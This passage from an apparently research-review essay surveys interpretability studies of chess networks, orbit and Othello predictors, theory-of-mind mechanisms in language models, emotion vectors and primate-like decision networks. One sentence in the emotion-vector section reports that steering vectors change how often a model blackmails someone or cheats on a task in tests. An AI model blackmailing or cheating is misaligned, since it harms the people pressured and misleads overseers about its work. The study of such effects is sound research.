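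The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. In one layer, replacing the activity at that square reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among all the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, the most influential would have lowered it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Leela has components called attention heads, which pass information between squares, and one of them often links the landing squares of the two moves. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just that link to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe also predicted the second move's landing square correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network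 with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, at least in difficult positions with one clear solution. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers alternative lines of play.

Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activity through the network's output stage to see which move Leela would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final layer chose something else. Patching and probing gave much the same results as before, so the look-ahead was working. Most of these solutions involved giving up a piece, and Leela's later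 layers increasingly favour safe moves. When steered away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A network could similarly contain an accurate version of someone's reasoning and still mispredict that person, because another part of the network outweighs it.

### Whether Maia looks ahead

Leela learned to play well, so its look-ahead is not evidence that networks trained to predict people look ahead too. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the Maia networks, though two studies have examined how their calculations change with the player's rating.

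In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of these heads increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, out of eight, as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve.

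However, a later layer does not necessarily deal with a later move. If the deeper heads were doing the extra planning, the shift should be larger for a checkmate that takes three moves than for one that takes a single move. Litman found no such difference. The first move of a three-move checkmate shifted by 0.12 of a layer more than the best alternative in the same position, a one-move checkmate shifted by 0.15 more, and even blunders shifted deeper.

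Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 still registers threats when it predicts a beginner's blunder, and they tested whether this information can affect its choice. They strengthened the internal features associated with the relevant threat or other concept. At the lowest ratings, this raised the rate at which the network picked the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. The information can therefore influence the move, but apparently has less influence when the rating is low. The study covered 172 concepts, all describing the current position, and left plans that span several moves for later research.

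A direct test would repeat Jenner and colleagues' patching on Maia at different ratings. If Maia represents beginners as people who don't look ahead, patching the landing square of the second move should affect its prediction much less at low ratings. If it finds the combination at every rating and then adjusts for the player's weakness, probes should still detect the second move when it predicts a blunder.

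### An orbit predictor that did not learn gravity

Researchers can't easily check whether a network has learned how people decide, because they don't know exactly how people do it. Planets are easier to test because the law governing their motion is known. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted their next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then studied how it learned a related task, assuming that a network that already used Newton's law would apply it there.

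The new task was to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's, divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on a small share of the true forces in our solar system, but it still predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

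The test is harder than it looks because the network had seen only positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But the network could have learned that the force weakens with distance even if it had to guess the masses, and three of the five formulas did not include distance.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained to continue games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. When they trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. A network that predicts people might likewise treat two people alike because they usually make the same choices, even though they want different things.

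This is compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that a transformer distinguishes between histories with the same next-symbol forecast. A network can represent a distinction that a probe can detect, yet make little use of it when learning something new.

### How language models track other people's beliefs

Language models can pass simple false-belief tests. In such a test, Alice sees an object and looks away, somebody moves it, and the model has to say where Alice thinks it is. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, asked whether models do this with a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. They compared stories about beliefs with stories about photographs, which go out of date when somebody moves the objects they show, and with short pieces of code in which a copy of a list goes out of date when the program changes the original.

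The researchers patched the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time. Some heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the current facts. Others, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. The first set was much the same in all three tasks. The effects of patching each head correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

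The signal also worked when the researchers moved it between tasks. They measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between out-of-date and accurate photographs, then added that difference while the model read a story about beliefs. This moved the model's answer towards the other location by 23.2 points on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 points for a difference taken from belief stories and 15.6 for one taken from code. Transfer to code was weaker, as differences taken from belief stories and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of one taken from code.

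This model therefore seems to answer questions about beliefs largely with a general mechanism for records that have gone out of date. People may do it differently. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that a region on the right side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But the model must also work out that Alice missed the move because she looked away, and it may use a mechanism specific to minds to do that. The researchers do not rule this out.

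A simulator has to keep the target's beliefs separate from its own, and language models seem to represent the two separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers probed models for what a character believes and what the reader knows. Steering along the directions they found changed the models' performance on false-belief tasks, including tasks not used to fit the probes. The representation of the character's belief changed with irrelevant details of wording, while that of the reader's knowledge was fairly stable. *Mechanist* (2026) reports separate attention heads for two kinds of belief, and compares failures to coordinate them with people's tendency to confuse their own view with someone else's. A predictor that used a theory would need the same separation, so these results don't favour simulation over theory.

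### Whether the same features drive a model's own choices

To test for reuse directly, researchers need to find a representation that a model uses for other people and check whether changing it also changes the model's own choices. The closest experiment so far is on emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

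The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Activities the model preferred tended to activate vectors such as "blissful", while those it avoided tended to activate vectors such as "hostile".

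Next, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it processed the words for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an unaltered one would now win 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect closely tracked how strongly the vector had correlated with the model's preferences before it was added (a correlation of 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also affect how often the model blackmails someone or cheats on a task in their tests.

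Patterns taken from stories about fictional characters therefore influence what the model chooses when it answers as the Assistant. This is good evidence of shared features, but it doesn't show a shared decision process. The researchers added the vectors to the words describing the activities, so the model may have represented some activities as more pleasant but chosen among them in the same way as before. In simulation terms, that would be a change to the inputs.

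It is also unclear whose emotion the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than staying with one character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a character, a user or a persona, and that an emotion concept may affect the output simply because it helps to predict text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) studies a similar direction, for how good or bad things feel, derived from first-person passages about mostly human situations. It says nobody yet knows whether a model has a representation of this kind that applies only to itself, and suggests trying passages in the second or third person, or about situations that only a language model could face.

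If a model uses the same features for others and for itself, it probably first learned them in order to predict people in text, and later training reused them for the Assistant's choices.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on decisions by adding a direction that makes a model gamble more and checking whether its forecasts of other people's gambles change too. They could also look for a direction that changes only the forecasts, which would suggest the model has at least some separate mechanisms for predicting others.

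### Likeness that comes from a shared task

A network can learn to make decisions much as an animal does without being trained on any record of what the animal did. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a task often given to monkeys. Some dots on a screen drift left or right while others move at random, and the network has to report the direction of the drift. It received a reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for answering too early or too late.

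In monkeys, cells in one brain area track the motion at each moment. Cells in another build up activity as the evidence accumulates, and the animal responds when that activity reaches a threshold. The networks developed a similar arrangement. About 75% of the units examined in an early layer tracked the current motion, and about 73% of those examined in a later layer built up activity over time. The networks were also slower and less accurate when the motion was harder to see. A probe of their developing choice showed that they sometimes changed it before answering, more often from wrong to right than the reverse, as monkeys do.

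The likeness depended on the training conditions. Networks that trained only on dots without random motion did no better, on average, than the 80.3% that a decision-maker could achieve from a single moment of motion. Networks that could not carry activity from one moment to the next seemed to respond only once a single unusually strong signal arrived. Noisy evidence and some form of memory, which monkeys also have, apparently led the other networks to accumulate evidence.

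*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with people. The researchers taught 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs, using the correct answers rather than the person's own.

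Both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule first and then had trouble with the exceptions. Training order also affected both in the same way. The table gives the percentage who followed both the rule and the exceptions in the final test.

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions at first, then more and more | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| The same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
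| Many exceptions at first, then fewer and fewer | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Some of this likeness comes from fitting, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to match people's average accuracy. But introducing the exceptions gradually helped the networks learn them in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise tested, so the benefit did not depend on the fitting. According to Rubruck and colleagues, the gradual introduction helps because such networks first learn whatever accounts for most of the answers, and features they have learned to ignore are then hard to bring back into use.

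These results make it harder to say why a network resembles the people it predicts. If Centaur's internal activity resembles a player's brain activity, part of the reason may be that both must track the same game. To test how much of the resemblance comes from learning to predict people, researchers could train one network on the correct answers to a task and an otherwise identical one on people's answers, then compare both with people.

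How the similarity arose doesn't matter for prediction. A network that gathers evidence the way a monkey does could use its own decisions to predict the monkey's, even if it had never been trained on a monkey's choices. But a shared task produces only the similarities that the task and its conditions encourage. Rewarding a network for trading mugs at a profit, for example, would not encourage it to set a higher price on a mug just because it owned the mug.
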